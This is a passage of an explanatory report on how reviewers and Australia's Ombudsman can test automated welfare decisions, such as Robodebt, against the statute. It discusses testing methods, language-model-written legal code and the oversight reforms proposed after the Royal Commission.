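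By April the error rate on the same cases had dropped from about 10% to 1.5%, although the model's name had not changed. A reviewer who tests a system in March needs to know that the agency is still running the same system in April. Simpson and colleagues recommend having a model draft the rules once and then running them on a fixed program. They work for a company that sells such a product, but the advice is sensible. The fixed program got all 225 of their test cases right, though they acknowledge that this is because it ran the same rules that supplied the correct answers.

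Bae warns about this kind of circularity. People usually grade a model's legal code against answers from someone who has read the same law, so code that shares that person's misreading gets a high score. He instead tested code for a Korean rule against 10,901 statements from companies' annual reports. The rule determines whether a company counts as a small or medium enterprise, a status that brings tax and other advantages.

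His own hand-written version of the rule agreed with the companies 89.1% of the time. For 2015 to 2017, agreement was 83–86% until he added a transitional provision and a limit on repeated grace periods, which raised it to 89–90%. Transitional provisions sit at the end of amending laws, where a programmer or a model can easily overlook them.

Four models then wrote the rule in code from different selections of the law. The advantage of Bae's method for choosing provisions shrank for three of the models when he graded the code against the companies' statements instead of his own reading. He had to withdraw a first round of tests because the names of evaluation files had appeared in 33 of 78 logs. A reviewer who uses a model to write her second program should keep the agency's manual and past decisions away from the model.

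Past decisions on record may have been unlawful, as many of Robodebt's were. The Korean companies were at least stating their own status, though they may also have misread the law.

Models may be more immediately useful for finding mistakes in individual files. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which a model flags possible errors in food-assistance cases and a person spends five minutes checking each flag. The study assumes that the model flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that staff correct 80% of the real errors they check. Even if staff checked every flag, they would correct only 64% of the errors the model could detect. An agency should measure both rates on its own files before relying on such a system.

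### Vague terms, discretion and disputed readings

The number of nights in a year is easy to encode, but many legal tests are not. Bae also examined German hospitals that perform fewer than the required number of certain procedures. These hospitals may continue performing them unless insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about their forecasts. Over four years of decisions, the share of hospital sites below the threshold that could continue rose from 34% to 64%. No fixed cut-off could have reproduced this rise, because insurers had changed how they applied the test.

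When the statute uses a vague term, the reviewer can test cases that clearly fall inside or outside it and check that the software sends the rest to a person. When the statute gives an official discretion, she can test whether the official gets the chance to use it. In the jobseeker system, she would have needed only one made-up case. If she had recorded a third failure without a reasonable excuse, she would have seen the software cancel the payment before the official could exercise the discretion.

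If lawyers disagree about how to read the statute, the reviewer can encode both readings and count the cases in which the results differ. Suppose they can't agree whether a night at the grandmother's counts, and this changes the result in 12 of the 149 sampled refusals. She can report that the dispute affects about 8% of refusals and ask for a ruling. If it changed none, she could postpone the question.

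Bae tested two plausible readings of a transitional provision against companies' statements. The readings gave different answers in 189 cases, and the statements supported Bae's reading in 130 of them. This is evidence of how companies understood the provision, but a court could still decide that most of them were wrong.

### Secret code and statistical models

Agencies often refuse to show outsiders their code. Hayes writes in *Advocacy in the Dark* that computer systems closed to the public contribute to the risk that hundreds of thousands of Pennsylvanians lose health coverage each year. Escher and Banovic asked for the benefits website's code and did not get it, but they could still test the site because anyone could enter a household's details. Most systems that make real decisions have no such public page, so a reviewer needs a copy she can run on invented people.

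Access to evidence also seems to matter in court. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists the Arkansas case among those in which challengers got full access to the evidence and the system changed. It lists a failed challenge to Indiana's automated welfare system as one with no access. A few cases can't show that access made the difference, since lawyers with strong cases may also be better at getting it.

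A statistical model has no written rule to put in the table, but the other steps may still work. If the model decides whether a parent has a child for 35% of the nights, the statute determines the correct answer, so the reviewer can recalculate cases and test pairs without knowing how the model works. If the model only picks people for investigation, the statute usually doesn't determine a correct answer for each person. The reviewer can then check whether the law permits the agency to use the characteristics the model uses, and whether the model selects similar people at different rates.

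### What a proof can establish

For some programs, a computer can prove that the code meets its specification in every possible case, which testing a sample of cases cannot do. The specification is a precise statement of what the program must do. For the agency's original software, it would be that a parent gets the allowance only if the number of term nights divided by 280 is at least 0.35. The software does this, so the proof would succeed, but the father with 145 nights would still not get the allowance.

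Proofs are still useful when an agency replaces old software. *IRONPROOF* (2026) presents a tool that translates COBOL into Python and tries to prove that the two versions behave identically. In one test, a language model translated 586 programs that the tool had already handled. The tool found 38 translations that behaved differently from the original and could not settle another 28, so 11.3% failed the check. On a set of business programs, 20 out of 25 failed. The tool could prove equivalence for only 52.6% of programs that other people had written.

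With a tool like this, the French benefits agency might turn its unreadable COBOL into something a lawyer and a programmer could check. But a perfect translation would reproduce every mistake in the original. To prove that the allowance software is lawful, the reviewer would have to replace the specification with one that counts all 365 nights, which she can get only by reading the statute.

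## Powers and oversight bodies proposed after Robodebt

To test an agency's rules against the statute, a reviewer needs access to the rules and to real cases, as well as lawyers, programmers, money and the willingness to publish unwelcome findings. Catherine Holmes's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) contains 57 recommendations, nine of which deal directly with how outsiders can check government decisions. The government agreed, fully or in principle, to the 56 numbered recommendations, according to the Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*. The remaining recommendation, which is unnumbered, was to repeal the freedom-of-information exemption for Cabinet documents.

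| Recommendation | Position in early December 2026 | Would it have let a reviewer reject the agency's reading in 2017? |
|---|---|---|
| 17.1: a legal framework for automation, with business rules open to experts | No framework law; some guidance | It would have helped outsiders to challenge the reading |
| 17.2: a body to monitor and audit automated decisions | Not done | Only if its job included checking lawfulness |
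| 20.4: publish significant social security rulings | Law | It would have supplied a contrary reading |
| 20.5: restore the Administrative Review Council | Law | No |
| 21.1: a duty to assist the Ombudsman | Law | No, but it would have produced evidence |
| 21.2: direct access to agencies' records | Law | No, but it would have produced evidence |
| 21.3: agency lawyers oversee replies to the Ombudsman | Internal policy at most | No |
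| 21.4: a log of communications with agencies | Internal policy | No |
| 21.5: referral of questions to the new tribunal | Law | Yes, though the Ombudsman already had this power |

The Ombudsman already had the power to disagree with an agency about the law. In 2017, Richard Glenn could have reported that averaged debts appeared contrary to law or rested on a mistake of law. Parliament did not change the section that gives this power when it amended the Ombudsman Act in 2025.

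### The duty to assist and access to records

The duty to assist and the power of direct access come from the Parliament of Australia's *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025*, which took effect on 15 February 2025 and also covers investigations that had already begun. Every official must now use their "best endeavours" to assist the Ombudsman, and agency heads must make sure their agencies do the same. The Royal Commission had proposed this duty only for investigations. Parliament extended it to all of the Ombudsman's functions, so it also applies when the Ombudsman makes preliminary inquiries or checks whether an agency has carried out a recommendation.

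The Act sets no penalty for breaching the duty, but a breach may break the public service's code of conduct. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS* (2025) tells officials to give the Ombudsman everything that could reasonably be relevant, even if it wasn't specifically requested. That instruction would have settled the argument inside Social Services in February 2017 over whether Louise Macleod's request covered the 2014 legal advice.

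Investigators can also now read and copy an agency's electronic records from their own office, after giving written notice of when they will do so. An agency head who doesn't provide reasonable help commits an offence, with a fine of 10 penalty units (a few thousand dollars). The agency has a defence if helping would put its records or systems at unacceptable risk. In that case, investigators could still inspect the records at the agency's premises, according to the bill's explanatory memorandum.

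The memorandum also said that agencies would probably partition their systems so that investigators could reach only relevant records. Iain Anderson objected that his office, not the agency, had to decide what was relevant. In its report, the Senate committee examining the bill recommended that the government consider clarifying that investigators could search independently. If Social Services had been able to decide which folders were relevant in 2017, it could have left out the one containing the 2014 advice.

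A body representing private colleges told the committee that investigators might read confidential business and student records out of context, and that this could damage an investigation. The Attorney-General's Department replied that remote access would not widen the range of information the Ombudsman could obtain, and that investigators could use that access only for a specific investigation.

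Civil Liberties Australia, an advocacy group, called the amendments "piecemeal" and said they did nothing to resolve individual complaints. Matthew Groves, a law professor, replied that the bill was a small and sensible part of a wider set of reforms, including a new tribunal. Groves is right that one amending Act can't do everything. A stronger objection, which the group didn't make, is that better access to documents doesn't help a reviewer who won't decide what those documents mean.

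In 2017, direct access could have led Glenn's investigators to the instructions behind the 2014 advice, which would have shown that the department's explanation was false. They would still have had to work out whether the 2014 or the 2017 advice was right.

The new power lets investigators inspect and copy "documents or other records", which presumably include business rules and source code, but the Act doesn't mention running the agency's software. An investigator who wants to test the software with invented cases will probably need the agency to set up a test copy, and the duty to assist gives her good grounds to ask for one.

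### Agency lawyers and the log

The Royal Commission wanted each agency's legal division to oversee the agency's replies to own-motion investigations. The 2025 Act doesn't require this. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report* (2023), an internal action list from July that year, proposed telling investigators to expect agency lawyers to take part. Investigators who suspected a lawyer was failing in their duties would take the matter to senior staff.

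This would probably help only a little. In 2017, Social Services left the 2014 advice out of its reply even though its lawyers had said the request covered it. A lawyer who oversees a reply needs the authority to stop it and enough independence to admit when the agency's legal position is weak.

The log of communications is also a matter of internal policy. The action list included an update, due by August 2023, that would require investigators to keep "a transparent record" of their communications about an agency's actions. A log can't settle a legal question, but a complete one could have shown a later Ombudsman or a parliamentary committee, without a royal commission, how Michael Manthorpe came to drop the part on legality from his 2019 draft. However, the recommendation doesn't require the office to publish the log.

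### Questions for the tribunal

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal on 14 October 2024, according to *Overview of the new Administrative Review Tribunal*, a guide by the law firm Hall & Wilcox. The Ombudsman Act now names the new tribunal in its two sections on advisory opinions, so the Ombudsman can still have a legal question referred to it. The Act's text on the Federal Register of Legislation allows this during an investigation, before the final report.

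Of the nine measures, this one comes closest to letting a reviewer reject the agency's reading of the law, but it only preserved a power that Glenn had and didn't use. He could have asked the tribunal whether an annual total, spread evenly, was enough to establish a debt. Ministers would have found it hard to present an answer against the department as one official's opinion. But the tribunal "may" give an opinion, so it could presumably decline, and an advisory opinion doesn't settle the law as a court judgment does.

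The Act also lets the Ombudsman ask the Federal Court to enforce a demand for documents, and either the Ombudsman or the agency can ask the court to resolve a dispute about the Ombudsman's powers. Neither provision lets the Ombudsman ask the court whether a debt is lawful.

### Publishing rulings and restoring the Council

Terry Carney's decisions on Robodebt came from the tribunal's first tier of social security review, which didn't normally publish its rulings. The Royal Commission recommended that the new tribunal publish first-instance decisions with significant conclusions of law or implications for social security policy. The Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024 requires the tribunal to publish such decisions.

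A reviewer who finds a ruling against the agency can cite it instead of relying only on her own reading of the law, and so can a welfare lawyer whose client has the same problem. But this only helps if somebody recognises that a ruling is significant, which is easy to miss when the decision concerns a few thousand dollars. The Royal Commission therefore also recommended that Services Australia and the Department of Social Services set up systems to find such rulings and show them to senior officials.

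The 2024 Act also restored the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that studies how the administrative review system is working. The Royal Commission suggested that the Council could have a particular role in reviewing how the government makes decisions, and wanted it to help train officials. The Council can warn agencies about a common legal mistake, but it doesn't decide whether a particular debt is lawful. Its predecessor published a report on automated assistance in decision-making in 2004, so officials had expert guidance for more than ten years before they built Robodebt. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* includes that report in its reading list.

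### Publishing the business rules

In Recommendation 17.1, the Robodebt Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Agencies would tell people in plain language that they use automated decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, and make business rules and algorithms available for "independent expert scrutiny".

Most agencies do not yet do even the first of these. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees privacy and freedom of information, reviewed the websites of 23 agencies that the law allows to automate decisions. Only four disclosed their use of automation in the information they must publish about their work, according to the OAIC's *Australian Information Commissioner highlights improved transparency and integrity for government agencies*. Outside sources suggested that two others were probably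 automating decisions without disclosing it. The other 17 may have had nothing to disclose, because an agency that is allowed to automate decisions may not do so.

A separate duty under the Privacy Act is due to start on 10 December 2026. Agencies and many companies will have to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions their software makes and the kinds of personal information it uses. The regulator, the OAIC, consulted on this duty in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026). A Centrelink recipient might have learned from such a general description that software used tax data to calculate debts, but probably not that it assumed she earned the same amount every fortnight.

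She could have learned that from the business rules. A welfare lawyer could have compared the averaging rule with the fortnightly income test and seen the problem in an afternoon. If the rules had been published, the Ombudsman would probably have received complaints that already set out the legal argument, though he would have gained no new authority.

### A law still in preparation

The government has moved slowly on the general framework. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, speaking to 46 stakeholders and receiving more than 40 submissions, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024). In August 2025 the department said it would use the feedback in its work on recommendation 17.1. BTW Media reported that the government's March 2026 implementation update still listed the framework and the work on audits as ongoing.

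In July 2026 the Attorney-General took the lead on a framework for federal agencies, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported. The framework is not yet law. In September, The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that the government had not committed to introducing safeguards or transparency rules for its departments' automated tools.

Support for a framework is fairly broad. In its *Submission on Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government Consultation Paper* (2025), the Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, called the consultation a "critical chance" to act on both recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. The *Submission to the Attorney-General Department consultation paper on ADM reform* argued that the department had concentrated on legislation and regulation and neglected enforcement. It also called for the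 framework to address faults across whole systems as well as individual cases. The jobseeker cancellations support the criticism about enforcement, since the relevant Act already required binding safeguards and nobody made the responsible department write them.

Until there is a general law, the main central control is advice to the officials who instruct the drafters of bills. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel has said since March 2026 that it expects new provisions on automated decisions to include transparency rules and safeguards. Such provisions usually treat the software's decision as one made by a minister, a senior official or the agency. This avoids the problem at Revenue NSW, where the law required an official to be satisfied and no official was. The provisions don't make the business rules correct, and the advice doesn't change the law for systems already running.

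Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would prohibit unlawful automation and generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to a computer-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks parliament. Agencies would have to assess the risks first, explain decisions to the people affected and let a human override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register of systems and give the Ombudsman review and audit functions.

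Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of the people she surveyed wanted mandatory rules. She consulted more than 760 people in her electorate, so the figure doesn't show what Australians as a whole think. The bill's more serious problem is that it needs the government's support to pass the lower house.

Prohibiting unlawful automation also adds less than it seems to, because the decisions it would cover are already unlawful. The department running Robodebt believed, or at least maintained, that averaging was legal, and it would have said the same under Chaney's bill. The audit function is more promising because it would make someone outside the agency responsible for checking its automated decisions.

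### What a monitoring body would check

Under recommendation 17.2, the government would consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions. The list of what the body would examine covers their "technical aspects" and their effect on "fairness, the avoiding of bias, and client usability", but not their lawfulness.

If such a body had audited Robodebt in 2017, its technicians would have confirmed that the software averaged income as the rules required, and its usability experts would have criticised the letters and screens. The body could also have said that making people find old payslips was unfair. Its report would then have been very close to the one Glenn wrote. It might have gone further and called the averaged debts themselves unfair, but the department could have answered that it was applying the law.

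The government could fix this by adding a few words to the body's remit, such as "whether each business rule has a basis in law". Or it could give the job to the Ombudsman, as Chaney proposes. The Ombudsman can already report that an action appears contrary to law, and this option avoids arguments about which of two bodies should investigate. But a small office that mainly handles complaints would have to learn to audit software.

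The government has done neither so far. When the Ombudsman's office investigated aged-care assessments for its October 2026 report, nobody was independently monitoring the system.

### Staff, money and the willingness to publish

None of the nine recommendations gives the Ombudsman more lawyers or programmers. The government committed $2.3 million over four years to the office for complaints and investigations, according to AAP's *Stronger watchdog powers to prevent robodebt repeat*. That averages $575,000 a year, which would perhaps pay for three or four experienced specialists if the office spent it all on them. By comparison, Services Australia received an extra $228 million for frontline services in 2023–24 alone.

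A small team could still do a lot. French researchers needed at most two person-months to rewrite their country's housing-benefit rules. An ombudsman can also hire barristers for a single question, as the New South Wales office did, and an opinion on averaging would have cost very little compared with the debts. But someone in the office has to notice the legal question first. Macleod's team noticed it in 2017, so a shortage of lawyers can't fully explain why Glenn's report didn't address it.

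The office's own performance targets may discourage it from speaking plainly. Its corporate plan for 2023–24, released with the action list, set targets for agencies to accept at least 75% of its formal recommendations and for at least 65% of surveyed organisations to be satisfied with its impartiality. An agency told that its debts are unlawful is unlikely to be satisfied, and may well reject the recommendation to repay them. The 75% target allows for some rejections, and acceptance is a useful measure because recommendations help only if they are followed. But the office could meet both targets more safely by recommending less contentious changes, such as clearer letters.

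The plan also promised "professional curiosity and courage". Anderson has mostly shown both in his reports since then, and he has said plainly that agencies acted unlawfully. But in both the apportionment and the jobseeker cases, the agencies had already accepted the legal problem. He has not yet been in Glenn's position, having to publish such a finding about an automated system while the agency insisted that it was acting lawfully.

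### Objections to stronger review

Agencies object that officials will stop asking for frank legal advice if an outsider can read it. Section 9 of the Ombudsman Act already overrides legal privilege, but advice handed over under compulsion generally can't be used in court against the person who provided it, and the agency can still claim privilege against anyone else. The New South Wales ombudsman's Act had an exemption for privileged material, but a state parliamentary committee could not see the need for it. The committee thought agencies appeared to use the exemption to frustrate the ombudsman's work, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Removing nine words*.

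Document requests can miss legal advice that is passed on in conversation. In January 2017, for example, a Social Services manager learned by word of mouth what her department's lawyer was going to advise. The Ombudsman can, however, require officials to attend and answer questions on oath. A reviewer can also read the statute without the agency's legal advice. That advice is useful mainly because it may show that the agency's own lawyers had doubts.

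Publishing business rules could help people exploit them, depending on the rule. If Centrelink sent letters only when the tax-office figure exceeded someone's declared earnings by $1,000, anyone who knew that could hide $900 without getting a letter. Knowing the averaging rule wouldn't have helped anyone conceal income, because it applied to a figure that came from the employer. Agencies could publish the rules that determine what people are owed, and show auditors the rules that select people for checking in confidence. This would be consistent with Recommendation 17.1, which provides for scrutiny by independent experts but doesn't require every rule to be on a website.

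The objection about cost is reasonable for small systems, since a full legal audit of software that schedules appointments would waste money. It is much weaker for a system that raises debts against hundreds of thousands of people. The Ombudsman's extra $2.3 million is less than half a percent of the $548.5 million that the Commonwealth agreed to pay in the second Robodebt settlement.

Some lawyers would also say that a body that rules on what statutes mean duplicates the courts' work and may get the law wrong. The disagreements among the judges in *Chaplin* show how easily it could make a mistake. But an agency that disagrees with the Ombudsman can publish its reasons and keep its rule until a court decides. The courts had little chance to decide whether Robodebt was lawful, because the Commonwealth conceded the point.
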